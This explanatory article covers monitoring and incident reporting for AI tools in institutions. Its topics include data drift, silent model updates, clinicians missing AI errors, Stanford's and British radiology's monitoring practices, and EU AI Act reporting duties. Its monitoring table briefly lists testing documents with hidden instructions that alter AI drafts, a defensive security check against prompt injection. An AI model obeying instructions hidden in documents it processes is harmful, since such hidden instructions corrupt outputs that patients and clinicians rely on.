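# Assurance and incident monitoring for AI tools used in institutions

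## How AI tools fail in use, and the terms for watching them

AI assurance means gathering and testing evidence that an AI tool is fit for its use, so that others can rely on the conclusion. Much of that evidence comes from monitoring, which means measuring a tool's behaviour, use and effects after it enters service. Hospitals, banks and public agencies now use AI tools to draft letters, summarise records and rank cases, and a tool that passed its tests can still go wrong when they use it.

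A hypothetical hospital group uses an AI tool to draft 20,000 clinic letters a month from recordings of consultations. A clinician reads and signs each letter. Of the drafts, 1%, or 200 a month, contain a material error, meaning one that could change a decision about a person, such as a wrong dose or a missing "not". Before buying the tool, the group tried it on 1,000 old consultations, found ten material errors, and decided that clinicians would catch most of them.

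The trial measured one version of the tool, on one year's consultations, with readers who knew they were looking for errors. A year later all of this may be different, and staff would find it hard to notice. Suppose the invented group has 400 clinicians who each sign 50 letters a month. At an error rate of 1%, the group gets 200 bad drafts a month, and each clinician sees one about every two months. If the rate doubles, the group gets 400, but each clinician still sees only about one a month, and hardly any of them will have seen enough to raise an alarm.

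The health service in England uses 27 different AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note and the letter. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, has collected some of their mistakes, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One patient's test result was "null demyelination", but the scribe left out "null", and the patient heard that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another scribe wrote down a different drug with a similar name. A hospital can learn from these cases which errors to look for, but not how often they happen, because the cases include only errors that somebody noticed.

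### The basic terms

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI tool and supplies it. The deployer is the institution that uses the tool under its own authority, here the hospital group. An incident is an event in which an AI tool contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone caught it or by chance. Laws and incident databases differ in what they count as an incident or a near miss.

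A London case falls close to the line between a near miss and harm. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, produced a summary for a family doctors' practice that listed type 2 diabetes and likely angina for a healthy man in his twenties. The man had recently been to hospital with tonsillitis. A member of staff spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. If the corrected version had gone into the file, this would have been a near miss. Instead, the man received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, and the mistake remained until a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test. Definitions differ on whether a needless invitation and a false entry in a medical record would count as harm.

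Ground truth is the correct answer used to judge a tool's output. For some tools, it becomes known without extra work. For example, a patient at high risk of missing an appointment either attends or does not. For a clinic letter, someone has to return to the recording and work out what the letter should have said. For a diagnosis, the correct answer may come years later, or never.

### How a tool that passed its test goes wrong

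Drift is a change over time in a tool's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes; label shift, where some outcomes become more or less common; and concept drift, where the same input now has a different correct answer. For the invented letter tool, a new children's clinic would cause covariate shift, an epidemic label shift, and a revised dosing guideline concept drift.

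Drift can also come and go with the weather. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard way of logging each use of a medical AI tool. They tried it on a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and logged 2.9 million predictions for 791,319 patients over eight months. They measured how well the model ranks patients by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who missed an appointment had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who came. Random scores would give 0.5. The model reached 0.646 on ordinary days, but in severe weather it fell by as much as 0.084, more than half of its margin over chance. Missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points in the same conditions. A yearly average would have hidden most of this, as well as the model's error in evening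 clinics, a tiny share of the total, where it predicted that 32% of patients would miss their appointments and 59% did.

A provider can also change a tool that is already in use. Many AI tools send their work over the internet to a large language model that another company hosts and can alter at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see, without public disclosure. The change may be to the model, the hidden instructions that accompany each request, a safety filter, or the rules that route requests to one model or another. A provider can replace a model without changing its name. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind the name several times. Its public change log records at least one of those upgrades, so a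 careful customer could have learned of it. But of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model now in service is the one in the safety documents.

It is harder to establish how often this happens without notice. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints, the addresses at which software calls a model, and tracked the probabilities of the first fragment of the reply. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, at seven of the ten companies they tracked. The average was a little under one change per endpoint per year, but rates varied widely, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints had none. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software around the old one. None of the four companies the team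 asked confirmed a particular change, though Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly.

An update that improves a model's average performance can still make it worse at particular tasks, an effect that *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls negative flips. After an update, the invented letter tool might write better prose but start misreading one dosing abbreviation.

Sometimes the data going into a tool changes although the tool itself does not. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. One input is the blood level of an enzyme, lactate dehydrogenase. In March 2023 Clalit's laboratories switched to a new test kit for the enzyme and the readings began to shift, which Clalit's input monitoring detected in the middle of the year. The damage would have been slight even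 without correction. In a simulation that Noori and colleagues describe, about 1% of patients would have had a risk score wrong by more than one percentage point after 18 months. A similar change in an input with more weight could have done much more damage.

Working habits on a ward can have the same effect as a new test kit. In the same study, an intensive-care model in Bern, Switzerland, gave lower risk scores as the latest blood test got older. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, scores fell from 0.18 when the test was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. Its developers had checked for this effect before deployment but found only a minor one, because their test data left out the moments when key measurements were missing. If a ward cut back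 on blood tests, its risk scores would probably fall even if its patients were no healthier.

A further difficulty with language models, mostly absent from older software, is that the same input can produce different outputs. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the model computes a probability for each possible next word fragment and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the probabilities also vary slightly without anyone intending it, depending on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time and which machine receives the request. At the University of California San Diego's hospitals, a language model reads patient records and answers questions for a report on sepsis care. Repeated answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average. But when asked whether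 a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, the model gave at least one conflicting answer for 36.6% of patients. The hospitals ask the same question several times and take the majority answer, which works for a yes-or-no question but less obviously for a letter. Repeated asking also can't catch an error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

These failures would matter less if the person who signs the letter reliably caught them. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75%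 of the physicians judged the drafts safe. If the same held for the invented hospital group, 70 to 90 letters a month would go out unedited with a material error. The real share could be lower, since this was a small simulation. It could also be higher, because more than a fifth of the drafts in the study were faulty, and a reader who meets one bad draft in a hundred has less reason to stay alert.

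Experience only partly protects people from following an AI tool's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to automated suggestions automation bias. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) points out that time pressure in clinics makes this bias worse, and that staff then copy uncorrected errors from one note into the next.

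### What there is to measure

No single measurement would catch all of this. The most systematic attempt to sort the measurements is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as report AI 800-4. It divides monitoring into six categories. The table gives the question behind each category and a possible measure for the invented letter tool.

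| Category | Question | Possible measure for the invented letter tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the tool still work as intended? | Share of a random monthly sample of drafts with a material error, judged against the recording |
| Operational | Is the service steady? | Hours of outage, and share of drafts ready within two minutes |
| Human factors | Do people understand the tool and use it well? | Share of drafts that clinicians sign without an edit, and seconds spent reading |
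| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | Share of test documents with hidden instructions that alter a draft |
| Compliance | Does its use follow the rules? | Share of letters with a record of the tool's version and the clinician who signed |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to people more widely? | Number of false diagnoses that spread from letters into other institutions' records |

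Inexpensive measures are easy to misread. The hospital group's computers can count unedited drafts at almost no cost, but the count may rise because the drafts have improved or because clinicians have stopped reading them. Telling these apart requires the sampled error rate, which can't be calculated without ground truth. Participants in NIST's workshops listed ground truth among the things they lack. Whether statistical methods can make up for its absence is a separate question.

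The six categories describe what practitioners talk about, and nobody has tested whether using them catches more errors. NIST's team began with 23 papers, held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from government, industry and research, and extended its reading to 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. The main finding was that good practice, validated methods and common terms are all still "nascent". Participants asked what to measure, how often, and even what distinguishes monitoring from an audit. A year after the workshops, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still described the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap.

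The field can draw on practices from older industries. In 2011, US bank supervisors told banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge it, and to keep comparing its forecasts with what happened. Medical-device regulation contributed vigilance, under which manufacturers keep monitoring a product after sale and report serious harm to the authorities. In its guidelines for medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration also stresses statistically valid monitoring in real use. Aviation contributed the study of automation bias and the practice of reporting near misses; NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI tools, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

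### Who should do the checking

Banking, medicine and aviation also settled, in different ways, who checks and who may see the results. For AI tools, both questions are still in dispute. Participants in the NIST workshops repeatedly raised them, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The provider knows when the model changed and the clinician sees the letter, but the patient may be the only one who knows the letter is wrong.

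Some hold that each institution should monitor its own tools, for its own managers and patients, because only the institution sees how its staff use them. Others want institutions and providers to report serious incidents to public authorities, so that hospitals can learn of faults found elsewhere. Because providers and deployers both have an interest in a good result, a third group wants independent assessors to do the checking, so that buyers and the public can rely on it. Some look to insurers, who pay when things go wrong and could charge less to institutions that show they use their tools safely.

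## The view that each institution should monitor its own tools

An AI tool can work well in one hospital and badly in another, and a local change can disrupt it even if the tool itself stays the same. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026), guidance for British hospital departments from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a breast-screening site that used an AI tool to pick out mammograms suspicious enough to call the woman back for more tests. After a routine upgrade to the mammography software, the tool flagged nearly half of all examinations, three times its earlier rate. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, and the rate returned to normal only after recalibration for the new version. The tool's provider had changed nothing and probably could not have seen the problem without the site's figures.

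In a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies advise users to expect even an unchanging tool to get worse as scanners, imaging protocols and patients change. They therefore recommend that users set up their own oversight. The same argument applies to other institutions. For example, a bank that starts lending to self-employed people changes the inputs to its credit model.

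Products that seem similar can also perform very differently on one hospital's patients. At the University Medical Center Mainz in Germany, Sarah Katharina Herber compared three commercial tools on 152 patients with lung nodules that a tissue examination had already identified. According to DI Europe's *AI after deployment*, detection rates were generally high, but the tools differed considerably in how they classified the nodules as malignant or benign. In some subgroups the false negative rate reached 70% to 100%. Those subgroups were small, and a study of this size at one hospital can't establish how the products would rank elsewhere, so another hospital would have to run its own comparison.

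Hospitals have little reason to assume that an AI tool's provider already monitors it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

The best-known warning concerns a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, provides the model. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan carried out an external validation, testing the model independently on patients Epic had not used. It missed most patients with sepsis and raised many false alarms. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) has reported that Epic disputed the findings. The result is now five years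 old and does not show how accurate the model is today. But hospitals that had bought the model relying on Epic's figures could have run the same kind of check on their own records.

The other half of the argument is that the institution using a tool can act on problems when outsiders cannot. The College's guidance includes a hypothetical case in which an emergency department uses an AI tool to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool is not approved for children. A child with bleeding in the brain waits several hours for a report because the radiographer who noticed the bleed assumed that the tool would flag it. The department then keeps the tool for adults and puts every child's head scan at the top of the list. The fault lay in what staff believed about the tool, so a test of its accuracy would not have found it, and nobody outside the department could have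 rearranged the list that afternoon.

British regulators already put some of the duty on the deployer. *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, guidance from the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), says that when a provider updates a tool, the deployer has to assess the effect of the change. In England and Wales, the clinical safety standard DCB0160 makes such monitoring a legal requirement. The MHRA also warns deployers not to assume that the developer will carry the full liability if a patient comes to harm.

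### What Stanford Health Care checks

The most developed example of local monitoring comes from Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe a framework that Stanford uses for both older predictive models and language models. It has three parts:

- **System integrity** covers whether the tool is running, whether it produces errors, and whether changes to the surrounding computer systems have had unintended effects. In a talk called *Trust but verify* (2025), Keyes described it as checking that a model can find its input data and deliver its output to the right place, quickly and reliably.
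- **Performance** covers whether the output stays accurate as medical practice, and with it the input data, changes.
- **Impact** covers whether the tool still benefits clinicians and patients.

A tool can pass one check and fail another. For example, a model may run without a fault for a year while its predictions get worse, or it may predict accurately while nobody acts on its predictions.

Keyes and colleagues start from the principle that staff must take specific action when a tool stops behaving as intended. Each tool therefore has a monitoring plan that states which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act if they change and what that person must do. This may mean updating, modifying or withdrawing the tool. The table shows a possible plan for the invented hospital group's letter tool, with invented thresholds.

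| Part | Metric | Review | Responsible person | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Share of consultations with a draft ready in two minutes | Daily | IT duty manager | Below 98%: return to dictation and call the provider |
| Performance | Material errors in 800 random drafts, judged against the recordings | Monthly | Clinical safety officer | 13 errors or more: warn clinicians, look for the cause, pause the tool in the worst-affected clinics |
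| Impact | Clinicians' time per letter, compared with the time before the tool | Quarterly | Medical director | No saving for two quarters: change how staff use the tool, or withdraw it |

The threshold of 13 is a compromise, since a lower one would detect more real problems but also have the safety officer investigate more false alarms. If the true error rate stays at 1%, the group should find about eight errors in 800 drafts, and chance alone would produce 13 or more in about one month in sixteen. If the rate doubles to 2%, the group would reach 13 in about four months out of five. The group writes the number down in advance to avoid arguing about it when errors rise.

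One of Stanford's own tools shows why the monitoring plan has to cover the whole process. The hospital built a model to find patients with undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs that can lead to amputation. After the model identifies a patient, someone has to ask about symptoms, notify the family doctor and refer the patient to a specialist clinic, which compares the blood pressure in the legs and arms. If staff stopped asking about symptoms, no patient would benefit, even though the model's predictions would be as accurate as before. Tsering (2025) reports in *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* that the monitoring plan covers all three parts of the framework. Tsering wrote the article three weeks after the launch, too early to report results.

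*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven language-model "automations" at Stanford, each of which applies fixed instructions to patients' records. For each new automation, clinicians first assemble a test set of records with agreed answers. The team reruns the test whenever the provider updates or retires the language model, which helps only if the team learns of the update. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' data and compares them with the original to check whether the software still retrieves the right records. Where possible, clinicians mark during their ordinary work whether they agree with the output, and their verdicts go into the test set.

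One automation reads inpatients' records and suggests who might be suitable for hospice care. In 81% of their feedback, clinicians agreed that the patient was or might become suitable. Of the patients they confirmed, 20% got a referral to inpatient hospice care. The 81% doesn't measure how many suitable patients the tool missed. The referral rate could be low because the patient or family said no, because doctors put off the conversation, or because Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit. Tracking referrals reveals the need to find out why the rate is low before judging the tool.

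The right target also depends on the job. For an automation that looks for infections after surgery, Stanford's target is for reviewers to confirm only about 10% of the flagged cases, because missing an infection is worse than checking an uninfected patient. For one that identifies surgical patients who might need another service to share their care, 77.9% of the feedback was positive, and the service saw half of the confirmed patients. A fourth, which looks for patients who could move to a less intensive site, has no performance figure because Stanford introduced it before feedback was being collected consistently.

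Stanford found it harder to monitor its chat tool, ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask any question about a patient's record. Only about 5% of users give feedback, and 67.3% of their ratings of summaries were positive. Shah and colleagues also ran an automated check on 719 summaries from autumn 2025. On average, each summary contained 0.73 statements with no support in the record and another 1.60 that contradicted it. A manual review during the pilot had found that most errors concerned the order of events, numerical values, who had done what, or the overall plan of care. Another language model made the automated judgements, so the averages include its mistakes, and many of the errors may have been trivial. Still, a hospital that relied on user ratings alone would have thought the summaries were much more accurate.

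The people who built these tools also chose the measures and reported the results. Shah and colleagues show that a hospital can sustain this kind of monitoring alongside ordinary care. They did not compare the hospital with a similar one that monitors less, so the number of errors the monitoring prevents is unknown.

### British radiology and the Leeds project

Few hospitals have Stanford's data scientists. The Royal College of Radiologists wrote its guidance for ordinary departments, and asks them to do four things.

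A department first makes an inventory of its AI tools. Since October 2024 British law has required this for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory records the company, the product, the current version, and the years in which the department installed the product and that version. The department then decides what to monitor in three categories: people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether the tool receives all the relevant images and returns results in time) and product (whether it is accurate). Next it collects data, above all by auditing the tool's output against pathology results, patients' outcomes or, if those are unavailable, radiologists' reports. Finally it acts on what it finds by reporting incidents, raising the problem with the provider and telling other hospitals. One named person is responsible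 for the monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director.

The College lets each department set its own thresholds but gives an example for a tool that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. If the rate of disagreement between the tool and the radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, the department could review the affected cases and watch all pneumothorax results more closely until it understands the cause. The disagreement rate alone can't show whether the tool or the radiologists got worse.

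The College also describes a way to test whether the tool improves detection. The department first runs it in "shadow mode", where clinicians can't see its results. Experts count the collapsed lungs that the tool found but radiologists missed in their original reports, and divide that count by the total number of confirmed cases. If there were 100 confirmed cases and the tool found four that the radiologists had missed, the "enhanced detection rate" would be 4%. The department repeats the audit once clinicians can see the results, to learn whether they actually catch more collapsed lungs.

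Recording the software version matters because an update can change a tool's results. After one update to a tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans, a department compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured size differed enough to change the follow-up. The comparison doesn't show which version was right, but a radiologist comparing measurements from before and after the update could have mistaken the change in software for tumour growth.

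The guidance is based on the advice of an expert panel, revised after 129 public comments, rather than on a trial. It does not cover language-model tools, so a hospital could follow all of it without ever checking a letter drafted by AI.

A project at Leeds Teaching Hospitals went further and automated much of the checking. Newton's Tree, a health technology company, built a service called FAMOS that monitors other companies' AI tools. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the service at two large NHS institutions with two commercial tools that read chest X-rays. The service is federated, meaning that each hospital's data stay on its own network and only aggregate results go to a central dashboard. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree.

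The team ran 898 old X-rays through the system at one site and 564 at the other, so the results did not affect any patient's care. The system looked for unusual images and for changes in what the AI tools reported. To detect those changes, it estimated from each patient's age and sex how likely a tool was to report each finding, then added up the evidence, scan by scan, that the odds of a positive report had doubled or halved. The team set the alarm limit so that chance alone would trigger an alarm about 5% of the time.

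At the first site, the software picked out 78 unusual images, most of which had real problems such as poor positioning. It also raised alarms for three findings from one AI tool and one from the other. Some of those alarms may be false, because the team tested many findings without correcting for the number of tests. The second site has no results for either kind of check because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them.

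Luis and colleagues also asked four readers at each site to accept or reject the AI tools' results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement did not rise at the first site. At the second, they estimated with a statistical model that it rose from roughly 70% to 83%. The readers may have been giving in to the tool, or they may have learned when to trust it, and without ground truth the researchers could not tell which. No individual reader's behaviour crossed the limit for a confirmed change. The study therefore doesn't support the claim in Newton's Tree's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, by the company's chief executive, that one site had "higher automation bias".

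The project shows that two hospitals can run such a service and display results on a dashboard within about 20 seconds. Luis and colleagues did not test whether staff would respond to an alarm, whether patients would be safer, or what the service would cost.

### The cost, and who can afford it

The main objection to having each institution monitor its own tools is the cost, which Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, has raised himself. AI may improve care, Shah told Scientific American, "but if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?" Keyes and colleagues also list the effort and expense as a problem for health systems with limited resources.

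Hardly anyone disputes that AI tools need monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of 19 frameworks for governing AI in health care, found that 16 emphasised monitoring and maintenance. But in practice, the interviews in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that most institutions monitor their tools ad hoc. One informatics chief at a major academic hospital recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing five years earlier, and that it began with a yearly check because "something would be better than nothing". The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews rather than automated dashboards. If well-funded hospitals are in this position, requiring every institution to monitor its own tools would leave patients at poorer ones with the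 least protection.

Small institutions have a statistical disadvantage as well as a financial one. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a draft letter against its recording. The invented hospital group's monthly sample of 800 drafts would take about 133 hours to check, nearly a full-time job, and would cover 4% of its letters. A small hospital drafting 1,000 letters a month with the same tool would also need to check about 800 to have the same chance of noticing a doubled error rate within a month, because that chance depends on the number of drafts checked and hardly at all on the share of letters they represent. It would be checking four letters in five, so the tool might save it little or no time.

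One reply is to share the work. If twenty small hospitals each checked 40 drafts and pooled the results, they would have a sample of 800 and could notice a bad update that affected them all. A federated service such as FAMOS could pool the results without moving patients' records. But pooling works best for shared faults, while the case for local monitoring rests on faults particular to individual hospitals. If the error rate doubled at only one of the twenty, its 40 drafts would contain 0.8 errors on average instead of 0.4, and nobody would notice. Shared monitoring would still need someone at each hospital who knows when scanners, patients or working habits have changed.

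Another reply is to match the effort to the risk. The College suggests regular audits for urgent conditions such as a collapsed lung, and lighter checks for tools that can do less harm. A department without the software for large audits can do a simple one by hand: take every X-ray that the tool flagged over some period and check whether it was right. This takes little time because few X-rays are flagged. But it can't find the collapsed lungs that the tool missed, which are the errors most likely to hurt someone. To find those, the department would also need to check at least a small sample of the X-rays that the tool had passed as clear.

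IHI proposes a minimum that most hospitals could probably manage: a fixed schedule, a stated set of metrics, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the tool. To work within limited capacity, panels at the University of California, San Francisco score each proposed measure for importance and feasibility and drop those that would be too hard to collect, according to the university's *IMPACC Monitoring*. This limits the work, but a dropped measure could be the only one that would reveal a particular fault.

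Institutions may be able to save on monitoring language models, because one model often does many jobs. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that hospitals monitor the capabilities that different tasks share, instead of building a separate programme for each task. A second language model would screen large numbers of outputs cheaply, and people would review the ones it flagged. According to the paper, however, many aspects of quality still lack an automated measure known to agree with human judgement.

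Two early pilots at Stanford, in which language models summarised patients' records, give another reason for caution. Two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one-eighth of the shift summaries for nurses were. A hospital that had tested summarisation only in the clinic would have greatly overestimated how well the nurses' tool worked.

A small hospital can benefit if a larger one finds a fault first and tells others. The College keeps a registry of which British hospitals use which AI tools and encourages departments to share their audits, but both depend on departments volunteering the information.

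## The view that serious incidents should be reported to public authorities

If hospitals share faults only voluntarily, one fault can hurt patients in many places before anyone connects the cases. Suppose 40 hospitals use the invented hospital group's letter tool, and its provider releases an update that misreads a dosing abbreviation. Each hospital may see one strange letter, correct it and blame the recording. An authority that received 40 reports naming the same version of the tool would suspect the update. It could also order the provider to correct the fault, which none of the hospitals could do.

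Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how a hospital in Tyler, Texas, asked the manufacturer about one of these overdoses. The manufacturer replied that it knew of no others, although the machine had already injured patients elsewhere. Three weeks later the machine overdosed a second patient in Tyler. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it.

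The European Union has based a reporting duty on this argument. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, lists giving authorities early warning of harmful patterns as the duty's first purpose. The duty is also meant to hold providers accountable, allow quick correction and build public trust.

### Who must tell whom under the EU AI Act

The duty covers high-risk AI systems. This legal category includes AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. A tool that only drafts letters would probably not fall under Annex III, though it might count as a medical device.

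Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that following those instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, even if nobody has yet been harmed. When it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

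Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data that deployers supply, and to write a plan for doing so. Article 73 requires the provider to report every serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 73* sets a reporting deadline for each kind of harm, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

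| Kind of harm | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |
| Any of these, if it is also a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states) | 2 days |

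These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must normally report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm or was reasonably likely to have caused it, or, after a death, as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

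Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model reports instead to the European Commission's AI Office, with exceptions that include medical devices. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country.

### A credit-scoring tool that excludes neighbourhoods

One example in the Commission's draft is a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods. Suppose a provider sells such a tool to banks, and one bank notices that it has refused almost every applicant from two districts, including people with steady incomes and no debts.

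The bank first has to decide whether this is an incident or malfunction. The European Commission counts misclassifications and any failure to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The bank then has to decide whether the tool caused the harm. Under the draft, it did if the harm would probably not have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, so it makes no difference that a bank employee made the final decision based on the score. Finally, the harm has to be one of the four kinds. Here it is a breach of fundamental rights, and the draft lists this case as reportable.

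The bank informs the provider within 24 hours, and then the authority. The provider has at most 15 days to report, or two if the tool is excluding people in three member states at once, since that would probably be a widespread infringement. If the provider doesn't yet know why the tool rejects these applicants, it can report the pattern and explain it later.

The provider's engineers may suspect that the model has learned to use postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, and may want to retrain it without them, but they must tell the authority first. The draft lists software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files among the changes that could destroy evidence. This need not keep a discriminatory tool in service, because the provider doesn't have to wait for the authority's permission after informing it, and the bank can stop using the tool at any time.

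On receiving the report, the authority informs the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality commission. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing the tool from the market if the risk is serious. It must also notify the European Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the provider sells the tool across Europe, someone then has to warn the authorities in the other countries. The draft is unfinished on this point, and its section on the Commission's role consists of the single line "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System".

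The same draft is unclear about whether a smaller version of the case must be reported. Its discussion of indirect causes gives the example of a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks one person as unreliable, so that the person is denied a loan. A few pages later, the draft limits reportable breaches of fundamental rights to those that interfere with the rights significantly and "on a large scale", which would exclude a single refused loan. The two passages are consistent if the example is meant only to illustrate indirect causes, but a bank employee looking for a matching example could easily conclude either that the refused loan must be reported or that it need not be.

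The large-scale test also makes early warning harder. Suppose 30 banks use the invented tool, each receives ten applications a month from the affected districts, and the fault has doubled the refusal rate there from 30% to 60%. A typical bank would refuse six of its ten applicants instead of three. Even without a fault, it would refuse six or more in about one month in twenty, so one bank's monthly figures are weak evidence of a fault. Across the 30 banks there would be about 180 refusals instead of 90, far more than chance could explain. But no single bank has a large-scale breach to report, and only someone with all the banks' figures can see that there is one. The provider might have those figures through its monitoring under Article 72, if the banks supply them.

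The Act doesn't attach the word "serious" to breaches of fundamental rights as it does to the other kinds of harm. The Commission's draft applies the large-scale test to these breaches because, without some filter, authorities could receive many reports that call for no action. The draft doesn't apply the test to harm to health, where serious harm to one patient is enough to require a report.

However, it excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider could argue that a clinician who accepted a wrong output made such an error. This argument seems weak where clinicians predictably miss mistakes, as most of the physicians did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, but the draft doesn't settle the question.

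### When the EU duties begin

None of these duties binds the invented banks or their provider yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities.

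Published guides differ on whether the postponement covers incident reports. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026, while the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give dates in 2027 and 2028.

The consolidated Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, shows how both could arise. The Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions. The one for high-risk systems postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which has no exception, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until those rules apply, there are no systems for Article 73 to cover. The same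 is true of Article 72. The deployer's duties in Article 26(5) are in Chapter III and are themselves postponed.

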